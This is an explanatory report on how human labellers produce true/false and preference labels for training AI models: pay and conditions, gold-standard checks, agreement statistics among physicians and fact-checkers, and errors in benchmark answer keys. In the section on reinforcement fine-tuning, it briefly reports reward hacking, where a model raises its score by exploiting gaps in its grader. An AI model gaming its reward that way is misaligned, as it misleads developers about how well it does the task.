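Journalists have taken up this work as their industry has shrunk. Nieman Lab found reporters on Outlier with more than a decade of experience in journalism. Gretel Kahn interviewed four freelancers for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. One of them, Khaleda Khan, spent six months at xAI working on its chatbot, Grok. She checked sources, traced how the model had arrived at its answers and corrected made-up facts, especially about politics, crime and news. She also corrected transcripts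 and reviewed videos.

The other three did little like true/false labelling. Darius Osborne looked for visual errors and inappropriate content in AI-generated videos for Meta, Bisma Farooq anonymised images and identified languages for Invisible Technologies, and Bettina Blass wrote rules for a German tool that turns press releases into news articles. Khan and Osborne earned more than they had in journalism, while Farooq and Blass said that journalism usually paid better. Khan's job shows that "expert" can mean someone who is good at checking things. A reporter who is excellent at tracing quotations to their sources may not know whether a dose of heart medicine is safe.

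Labellers often can't discuss their work openly. The contractors spoke to Cox anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. The American union CWA complains that restrictive non-disclosure agreements deter data workers from organising.

### Permitted sources and unfamiliar subjects

In July 2025, Business Insider found a spreadsheet that Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. It listed more than 120 websites that labellers working on Anthropic's models could use, including the Mayo Clinic, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the financial research company Morningstar, the US National Archives and ten American universities (infoDOCKET, 2025). It also listed sites to avoid, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that Surge had created it. If so, Surge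 was deciding which sources counted as reliable without Anthropic's knowledge.

According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, the project aimed to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. The list of websites may therefore not have governed true/false labels specifically. Futurism reported that Surge also had safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, which covered medical advice among other topics.

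A source list stops labellers from relying on a stranger's blog and lets a reviewer quickly check the page they used. But it also changes the meaning of "true" to "an approved website supports this", which is close to the standard that made GopherCite better at giving supported answers without making it more truthful. Labellers who read the same page will also tend to make the same mistake. If five of them read a page that gives only the general warning about aspirin, all five may mark our claim true. The cardiologist would have to find an approved page that mentions Kawasaki disease to mark it false.

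Labellers may also have very little time. An earlier Bloomberg investigation, quoted by OSnews, found that Google's chatbot raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Professional fact-checkers took about three times as long to check a short biography. Raters without specific expertise were judging answers about medication doses and state laws.

Until December 2024, Google's guidelines told raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The rule then became "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could skip a prompt only if much of the information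 was missing or if the content was harmful and needed special consent forms.

Google answered that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. This defence is partly fair, since someone with no medical training can tell whether a table of doses is readable. But if the same person also rates the table's accuracy, that rating is of little use, and a developer can discount it only if the note about missing expertise stays attached. Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, bad ratings would mislead it about how accurate Gemini is.

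### Hidden test items

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) describes two common ways of checking labellers. Developers can measure how well labellers agree with one another, or compare labellers' marks with the developers' own "gold-standard" labels. When OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, it compared candidates' labels with its researchers' labels and tended to reject candidates who agreed less than 75% of the time.

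After hiring labellers, a company can keep checking their work by hiding gold-standard items among the ordinary ones, so that labellers can't save their effort for the test. But it needs a lot of these items to judge a person reliably. If it hides 20 and removes anyone who gets fewer than 15 right, a labeller who is right 90% of the time has only about a 1% chance of removal, but one who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of staying. With 100 hidden items and the same 75% cutoff, that 42% falls to about 16%. Hidden items are expensive because the company has to establish each answer beforehand and then pay labellers to mark items that yield no new label.

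These checks work well against people who aren't trying. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random, or sometimes deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Someone who marked claims true or false at random would have only a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, and someone who deliberately reversed every mark would do even worse.

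Hidden items are less useful for identifying expertise. If the stored answer for "Children should never take aspirin" is "true", the cardiologist who answers "false" is marked wrong. After a few more items like that, the company could lose its best labeller.

### Second reviewers and labels written by AI

OpenAI's projects employ contractors to review other contractors' work, partly to catch people who use AI. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use detection programs such as GPTZero, because these are unreliable. They also may not use AI, even to translate a comment or correct its grammar. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and work that comes in suspiciously fast. The document advises them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to tell the labeller what made them suspicious, since that would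 make AI use easier to hide.

Companies dismiss people for using AI to do this work. Cox interviewed three contractors working for OpenAI, and two knew of dismissals. One of the three admitted to using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that the companies had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Mercor says that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. We can't tell from these accounts how many people go undetected. Most of the warning signs, such as dashes, appear in written comments, so when someone submits only "false", how fast they worked may be the only clue.

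If a doctor pastes the aspirin claim into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the chatbot's judgement is recorded as the doctor's. That judgement may well be correct, since current models answer many medical questions correctly, and it could easily be better than that of a tired, rushed contractor. But developers pay experts largely for the questions that models get wrong. If the chatbot makes the same mistake as the model in training, the label will strengthen that mistake.

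Labellers' undisclosed use of chatbots also undermines the second review. If both labellers ask the same chatbot, their agreement shows only that the chatbot is consistent. Developers can measure how often an AI grader is wrong and allow for it only if they know it is being used. If the labels go into a test, a company may believe it has compared its model with physicians when it has partly compared it with another model.

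### Adjudication and export

Suppose four labellers have marked the aspirin claim true and the cardiologist has marked it false. The company can go with the majority, ask a senior specialist to decide, or have the five discuss it until they agree. It can also export the share who marked the claim true, 0.8, instead of a plain "true". With the logistic loss, training then pushes the reward model's estimate towards 0.8 instead of 1.

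Coyne thinks a plain yes or no may be defensible for objective facts, because of an argument that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of five labellers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But labellers who share a source list or a chatbot don't make independent mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to 80%. Some developers use statistical methods to give more weight to labellers with a better record.

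In the aspirin case the majority is wrong, and a score of 0.8 would show that someone disagreed but not why. Ideally, the adjudicator would read the cardiologist's comment and either mark the claim false or narrow it to "Children with flu should not take aspirin", which all five labellers could accept. This takes longer than counting votes, and it only works if the guidelines ask labellers to give reasons.

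### Companies that use their own specialists

Hospitals, law firms and software companies can use their own specialists' judgements to adapt an existing model through a service called reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains that they upload questions with the answers their specialists consider right and choose a grader, whose scores serve as the reward. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI made the service available for o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models.

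OpenAI advises companies to check first that qualified experts agree on the answers. The experts should work independently, with only the instructions and information that the model will get. If their answers differ, OpenAI suggests revising the task. This is sensible for a company that wants its training to work, but it also means that questions on which experts disagree tend to drop out or change before training begins.

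Ambience Healthcare, which makes software for writing up medical appointments, used the service to train a model to assign ICD-10 codes, the standard diagnosis codes that American hospitals need for billing. To test the model, the company assembled a "gold panel" of complex cases from several specialties, with at least four expert clinicians agreeing on the codes for each case. It then recruited 18 other board-certified physicians, as NBC Miami reported, and compared their coding with the model's.

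The model beat the physicians by 12 percentage points, according to VentureBeat. Ambience's press release, which the National Law Review carried, gives the same lead as a relative improvement of 27%. If both figures describe the same measure, the physicians scored about 44% and the model about 56%, neither of which is very high. The physicians' low score suggests that Ambience was right to make several clinicians agree on the test answers, because one physician's codes would have been a poor answer key. It may also mean that some codes are a matter of judgement, in which case the model may partly have become better at matching the panel's habits. Ambience ran and announced the test itself, and the test measured the finished model's performance, not the quality of the training labels.

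During training, Ambience worked through the specialties one at a time and had to deal with reward hacking, as its representative discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Cracking the Medical Code*. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing the task better. The specialists' knowledge reaches the model only through the grader, so the model can exploit any gap in the grader.

OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform that offers this route, according to a notice in its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*. New customers can't use the platform, and existing ones can start training jobs only for the coming months.

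### What is a labeller's judgement for?

Ambience treated the panel's answer as correct and OpenAI treated its researchers' answers as correct, but these are different kinds of standard. Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear why a labeller's judgement should count at all. He distinguishes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Labellers apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge themselves.
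- **Evidence.** Labellers give the designers independent information about something, such as whether a claim is true.
- **Authority.** Labellers have a right to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

The role affects how a developer should run almost every step of the work:

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the work | What an expert's dissent means |
|---|---|---|---|
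| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' labels, or measure agreement | The expert made a mistake |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Measure agreement | The expert may be right |
| Authority | A random or representative group of the public | Neither method fits | The expert lost a vote |

The wording of the question should change too. Coyne's example for extension is "Which best fits company policy?", and for evidence it is "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Evidence can also be about what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive. In that case, a developer needs a representative group and should keep the percentage who gave each answer, because it wants to know how opinion varies.

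InstructGPT was an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A 2022 Anthropic project came closer to the evidence role. Anthropic mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. But it also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which Coyne thinks weakened their independence, though he allows that it may have been necessary.

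Coyne recommends the evidence role for questions of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, because the designers know no more than the labellers. This seems right, because if labellers only extend the designers' views, a "true" label means only that the company would call the statement true, and there is little reason to hire an expert such as a cardiologist. The question of which role labellers have arises in practice with xAI's guidelines for its tutors.

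A developer could reply that it wants its model to be truthful, so labellers who look for the truth are extending its wishes. Coyne accepts this, but points out that the developer should then choose people for their ability to find the truth, not for their agreement with the designers. That counts against a 75% agreement test on factual questions. Hidden test items can still be justified if their answers come from a source such as a biopsy or a court record, because they then test the labeller against something other than the designers' opinion. A company that removed nobody would also keep the people who answer at random.

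Authority fits questions of truth least well, but Coyne applies it to the awkward case of whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He acknowledges that there is a fact about who won, but thinks that refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the public should have a say. A representative group could reasonably decide whether the model should answer, but not who won, so a developer would need to collect the two judgements separately. Coyne recommends this approach generally, with different labellers and rules for different qualities of a response, although he admits that it would cost more and that someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

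He also warns about companies that publicly misstate the role their experts play. A company might announce that independent doctors judged its model's medical answers, after removing the doctors who disagreed with its answer key. If the model then gave dangerous advice, the doctors would appear to share the blame for the company's judgements.

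## How often do experts agree that an answer is true?

In the studies with the clearest figures, two experts who judge the same answer independently give it the same mark about 75% to 85% of the time. If nearly every answer is true, two people could agree almost that often by chance. Researchers therefore usually also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

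Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which both experts give the same mark. Suppose two paediatricians mark the same 200 answers about children's medicines:

| | Second marks true | Second marks false |
|---|---|---|
| First marks true | 165 | 15 |
| First marks false | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. Each of them marks 180 answers true, or 90%. If they handed out the same marks at random, both would mark an answer true 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and false 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

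- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
- kappa = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many papers call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These boundaries are only conventions, which the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977.

If the paediatricians had agreed on 85 true answers and 85 false ones and split evenly on the other 30, their agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.70.

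The low figure in the first case reflects real disagreement about which answers are false, not just a quirk of the formula. The first paediatrician marked 20 answers false, and the second agreed on only 5 of them, compared with the 2 expected from random marking. They agree that most answers are true, but their disagreement about the false ones matters in training because, under GRPO, the rarer mark has the stronger effect on the model.

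The same thing happens with real experts. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues were adapting a health test for Japan and had pairs of physicians review its marking criteria. The reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, yet kappa was close to zero. Both approved 93.6% without comment, so they can almost never have raised the same objection.

Some measures penalise lopsided marks less. PABAK doubles the percentage agreement and subtracts 1, which gives our two paediatricians 0.70. Gwet's AC1 gives them 0.82. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha work for more than two labellers and behave much like Cohen's kappa. Agreement on the same marks can therefore look poor or excellent depending on the measure, so comparing two papers requires knowing which measure each one uses.

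### Physicians

The largest published set of expert judgments of AI answers comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Physicians judged whether a model's response met a given criterion, such as seeking missing information or referring an emergency. Their yes/no judgments are not purely true/false labels, because many of the criteria concern good practice more than truth.

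Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. Each case was one conversation, one response and one of 34 criteria, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. A rough calculation from these totals gives a kappa of about 0.37.

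HealthBench's creators put the disagreement down to ambiguous criteria and conversations, and to differences between physicians in specialty, tolerance of risk and reading of the instructions. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for such patterns and mostly didn't find them:

- The criterion that physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.
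- Disagreement was 20.8% in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably.
- Removing the marks of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.
- Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the response together explained about 1% of it.
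- A statistical model that had the full text of the conversation, response and criterion did no better than chance at predicting where physicians would disagree.

The paper's most prominent figure is that 81.8% of the variation in physicians' marks lies in individual cases. That variation includes real differences between good and bad responses, on which physicians may have agreed perfectly, so it doesn't measure disagreement. The figures for disagreement are more relevant, and there the criterion leaves at least 93% of the variation unexplained. The specialty result is weaker than it looks, because the dataset doesn't record physicians' specialties and the researchers had to guess them from the cases each physician had judged. They could have missed a real advantage for a cardiologist judging heart questions.

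In the Japanese study, two physicians also independently judged whether AI answers to 79 consultations adapted from HealthBench met each criterion. On the 911 criteria that had the same wording for both, they agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.512. The percentage is slightly lower than in HealthBench, but the kappa is clearly higher because the final marks were almost evenly divided between "met" and "not met". The two physicians' total scores for a response still differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect response gets 1. Using one physician's totals as the reward would often train a model quite differently from using another's.

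*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match to a true/false label. Five AI models answered questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for exams. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. On the 200 questions that all ten judged, pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, and the average kappa was 0.612.

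Here most answers from the weaker models were false, so the labels were imbalanced in the opposite direction. Physicians agreed more often on answers from Gemma 3 4B than on those from the larger Gemma 3 27B (89.1% vs. 82.9%), but kappa was lower for the 4B model (0.618 vs. 0.656).

This level of agreement is probably near the upper end of what a developer can expect, because the answers were short, the physicians could see the flashcard's own answer, and the calculation left out any answer on which one of the pair had abstained. Even so, in a further 3,600 questions with two physicians each, about 15% of the answers had no majority after the first round. A tenth physician settled most of these. The physicians hardly agreed on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.208.

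Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found a kappa of 0.709. This is higher than the kappa for pairs of physicians because a majority varies less than any one physician. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the whole panel, so it agreed with the panel about as closely as a typical member did.

*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) reports a much smaller check that supports the same conclusion. Three medically trained labellers judged whether the stored answers to 30 questions agreed with clinical guidelines. All three gave the same mark on 66.7% of the questions, and pairs of labellers agreed on 77.8% on average.

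Experts also disagree in work that doesn't involve judging AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category. In trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, the kappa for major depression was 0.28. When a developer hires doctors to label answers, the labels will reflect these ordinary medical disagreements as well as the doctors' knowledge.

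### Images, science and news

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) collected correctness labels on a wider range of subjects to test reward models that handle both pictures and text. The answers covered general questions, mathematics and 30 college-level subjects. Three experts, recruited through Surge AI at $250 an hour, marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the majority decided the label.

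In early trials, all three experts agreed on 61% of the answers. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, this rose to 75%. When the experts split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so these figures correspond to about 74% and 83% agreement between pairs. The 83% is close to the rate among the German physicians.

The new instructions told the experts to do three things:

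- Count serious omissions as errors. "This is a photo of a person" is a true caption, but it is a useless answer to a request for a detailed description.
- Ignore minor or debatable faults. In the trials, some experts had objected to answers because a liquid on a garage floor might have been oil and not water, when the picture didn't settle it.
- Look for particular kinds of major error, namely misreading the image, faulty reasoning and wrong facts.

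Part of the gain in agreement comes from asking an easier question. Experts told to report only major errors will let small falsehoods through. All five labellers might accept "Children should never take aspirin", including the cardiologist who knows that aspirin is used to treat children with Kawasaki disease. The labellers would agree more often, but their labels would be weaker evidence of whether the claim is exactly true.

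GPQA, a 2023 test of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, checks agreement in another way. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions, and other specialists in the same field answered them without seeing the stored answers. Their answers matched the stored ones 65% of the time. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and correcting for chance as kappa does gives 0.53. Discounting clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises the match rate to 74%. Skilled people from other fields managed only 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Answering a hard question from scratch is harder than judging a written answer, so this test probably understates how well the same specialists would agree as labellers.

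Fact-checkers agree with each other little more than physicians do, and on some material they agree less. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, had expert evaluators check individual claims, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.39. Senior fact-checkers decided the final labels. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A strict checker would mark that false and a lenient one might accept it, much as with the "never" in our aspirin claim.

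Percentage agreement is especially misleading in this field. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of 115,952 claims true, presumably because they tend to pick claims that look doubtful. Two people who each labelled a random 8% of claims true would agree on about 85% of the claims, but their kappa would be zero.

Agreement was higher in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), where Fleiss' kappa was 0.637. The labellers were not professional fact-checkers, but they worked from articles in which someone else had already gathered and weighed the evidence on each claim.

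Expertise can matter even when experts seldom agree with each other. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), lay people checking medical claims reached a kappa of 0.24 and biomedical experts about 0.22, but the experts' combined verdicts were closer than the lay people's to those of the project's own trained labellers. People who know little about a subject can agree because they all make the same obvious mistake. Unanimous experts can also be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't establish that a label is true.

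### Are preferences less reliable?

In percentage terms, experts agree about as often on whether an answer is true as on which of two answers is better. Researchers on OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77%. For InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each of the two options is chosen half the time, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

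Kappa is lower in newer preference collections. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four labellers per pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five labellers per pair. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the medical ones because they are weighted to count a near miss as less serious than a complete reversal. Labellers clearly diverged on which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

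Training labellers doesn't eliminate disagreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared outside labellers from the general public with highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of training. Each group judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics, and could call a pair equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other saw no difference, a milder disagreement that a true/false label can't record.

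The reasons for disagreement differ more than the amounts. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and noted why labellers might have split, often finding several reasons for one pair:

| Reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
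| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is a matter of taste, so more careful labelling would not remove it. True/false labels should not depend on taste, which is a good argument for asking experts about truth separately. The agreement figures only partly support this argument. The German physicians' 0.61 is far above MultiPref's 0.27, but the figures for HealthBench and *NewsBench* are about the same as HelpSteer2's.

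### The same labeller, twice

All these figures come from comparing different people. Comparing a labeller's marks with their own earlier marks shows how much of the disagreement might come from individual inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two public datasets. On scales out of 100, people score chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

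The median labeller was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different words.

The PRISM figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Only 20% of all pairs in that collection were inconsistent, so the labellers who contributed the most pairs must have been much more consistent than the median labeller. The similar pairs in PluriHarms also weren't all equivalent. For the pairs that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

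Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. They think people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. That is plausible when people score "Hello" out of 100, but less so when a paediatrician judges whether aspirin is safe for a child with flu, because the paediatrician has learned the answer and can look it up.

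Still, experts don't always give the same answer twice to a borderline question of fact. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same biopsies a second time and, for atypia, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the 22.5% disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency. A developer could measure it cheaply by sending a few hundred answers back to the same experts some weeks later.

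### Why experts disagree, and what instructions can change

The HealthBench results suggest that a few careless labellers are not the main cause of disagreement, since removing the outliers changed almost nothing. Occasional slips by good labellers seem to matter more. In GPQA, discounting the mistakes that specialists later recognised raised their score from 65% to 74%, closing about a quarter of the gap to 100%. Telling labellers to be careful probably does little to prevent slips. More time, better pay and a second look seem more promising.

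Experts also disagree when one of them is working outside their field. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, rated the patients "comparable" in 22 scenarios, mostly ones unrelated to the digestive system. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06, partly because the other verdicts nearly all favoured the same simulator. Agreement rose sharply on the 19 scenarios where the gastroenterologist gave a definite verdict.

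Instructions can help by letting people abstain. In the German study, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. If the physicians had been required to choose, many of their guesses would have been indistinguishable from expert judgements in the data. Google's rule against skipping specialist questions could easily have this effect.

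Better instructions help most when the question itself is vague. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of AI systems that talk to patients, put very specific questions to its labellers. At the other extreme, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, report how clinicians compared AI answers on safety in general. Here they are with the German study in between:

| Question | Source | Kappa |
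|---|---|---|
| Did the system ask whether the eye was red? | *When Patients Cut In* | 1.00 |
| Did it make all three required points about sensitivity to light? | *When Patients Cut In* | 0.83 |
| Is this medical answer correct? | Philipp and colleagues | 0.61 |
| Which answer is better on safety? | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | 0.31 |

The tasks differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense because anyone can see whether a transcript includes a question about redness. On the three required points, the two labellers disagreed in 5 of 60 dialogues, mostly over how strictly to read the advice on when to seek further help. They settled all five by discussion. A developer can use this pattern by breaking "Is this answer true?" into narrower questions, at the risk of leaving out whatever those questions don't mention.

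Some questions are badly written. The full text of one HealthBench criterion is "Uses heavily technical terms like." Physicians have to guess how the sentence was meant to end, and the Japanese team added an ending.

For harder judgements, a detailed rubric and regular discussion seem to help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians used a structured rubric to rate how chatbots responded to simulated users, and met for check-ins during the work. Their overall reliability was 0.77, which is high for such a difficult subject. In 27.5% of their 229 disagreements, however, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm".

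Experts may also disagree because a clearly worded question lacks the facts needed to answer it. For example, how much aspirin a child can take depends on whether the child has flu or Kawasaki disease. Some labellers will assume the usual case, and others will think of the exception. Physicians had separately tagged part of HealthBench for this kind of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement was 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

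Sometimes the missing fact is the country. In one conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a criterion required the response to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues translated the criterion literally and applied it to 54 AI responses in Japanese, and none passed. When they changed it to ask for Japan's number, 48 of the 54 passed. Instructions to labellers can't supply such facts for every question, so someone has to add them to the question or the criterion before marking starts. Most disagreement would still remain, since the tags for missing context and other uncertainty explained only about 3% of its variation.

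On questions that HealthBench's physicians had tagged as medically uncertain but otherwise clear, disagreement was 13.4%, almost the same as on questions with no uncertainty. This doesn't show that experts in a field agree on disputed facts, because the physicians were judging responses against criteria and may well have agreed that a good response should admit the uncertainty. They would probably have split more often if they had marked a disputed claim itself true or false.

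HealthBench's criteria show signs of such disputes, and several of them could come from different physicians. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman who takes an antidepressant asks about feeling groggy. One criterion gives 7 points to a response that suggests splitting or skipping a dose. Another deducts 10 if the response recommends such a change without first advising her to consult her psychiatrist, so the same sentence could earn both. In the Japanese review, a physician objected that stopping an antidepressant unsupervised risks withdrawal and relapse, and the team changed the 7 points to a 10-point penalty.

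Repeatedly revising the instructions doesn't always make experts agree. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) had five experts check the same five medical claims against the same research abstracts. The task was revised over several rounds with the experts' help, yet agreement stayed low. On three of the claims, all five experts concluded that none of the abstracts was relevant. On the other two, they reached that verdict in half of their judgements. Five claims are very few, and kappa is unstable when most verdicts are the same. But these experts had clear instructions and the same evidence, and still interpreted the evidence differently.

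A developer can always make experts agree on a disputed claim by stating in the guidelines which side counts as true. In Coyne's terms, the experts then extend the developer's views and no longer give evidence.

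## How often are accepted labels wrong?

In 1970, a panel of paediatricians would almost certainly have labelled as true the claim that a child with flu could take aspirin for the fever. They had trained from similar textbooks and had seen aspirin reduce many fevers. Their unanimous label would have been wrong, but researchers did not link aspirin to Reye's syndrome until around 1980.

Agreement among labellers can't reveal a systematic error, because adding more labellers just repeats the same mistake. A majority vote helps only with random errors, which vary from case to case.

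Suppose a textbook is right about 95% of claims and wrong about 5%, and each of five experts independently gives the textbook's answer 90% of the time. Any two experts will agree on 82% of claims, which is close to what researchers find with real experts. But they will agree just as often on the claims the textbook gets wrong, so no measure of agreement could identify those claims. A majority vote of the five gets about 94% of the labels right, and a vote of a thousand experts would raise that only to 95%.

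Finding out how often accepted labels are wrong requires checking them again, ideally against better evidence than the first experts used. Developers rarely publish the labels they train on, so most of what we know comes from public tests with answer keys.

### Checking the answer keys

MMLU is a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers 57 subjects, from law to virology. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had experts re-check 100 questions from each subject, a set they call MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, unclear wording or more than one right answer. The rate varied widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they examined had an error.

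Error rates are higher in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Specialists wrote the questions and answer keys, and other experts reviewed the questions that leading models had failed (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). The writers of the best questions shared $500,000 in prizes.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and hadn't been required to check its accuracy fully. One question asked for the rarest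 noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the accepted answer was oganesson. Physicists had made at most a few atoms of it by then, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect it would be a solid rather than a gas.

The exam's organisers did their own check and arrived at 18%. Some of the gap may depend on what counts as "misleading". Even by the lower figure, nearly one in five of these expert-written and expert-reviewed answers was wrong or at least disputed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar rate in physics, where 16 of 99 questions from the exam had a key that was incorrect or made no physical sense. This isn't a random sample either, because the researchers picked questions with one exact answer that took several steps of reasoning.

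In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Many of the revisions only fix the explanation, so 73% is not the share of keys that are wrong. The models' scores allow a better estimate. On text-only items where the team had changed the question or the key, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its score on all the text-only items rose by about 10 points. If the scores on other items stayed the same, the changed items make up about 10/38 of the total, or 26%. The same calculation for the other six models gives 24% to 29%.

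About a quarter of the text-only items probably had a fault in the question or answer key that the team thought worth correcting, and some of the uncertain items may be faulty too. The rise in scores is weaker evidence that the corrections are right, because the team used models' answers to help find faulty items and then tested similar models on the corrected version.

Some corrections are also debatable. One item was about a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them, and the question was what share the target accepts if both are the same model. The first expert's key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The reviewers' new key, exactly 1, is correct in theory, but the original seems to be right for real hardware.

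### Why hard questions have worse keys

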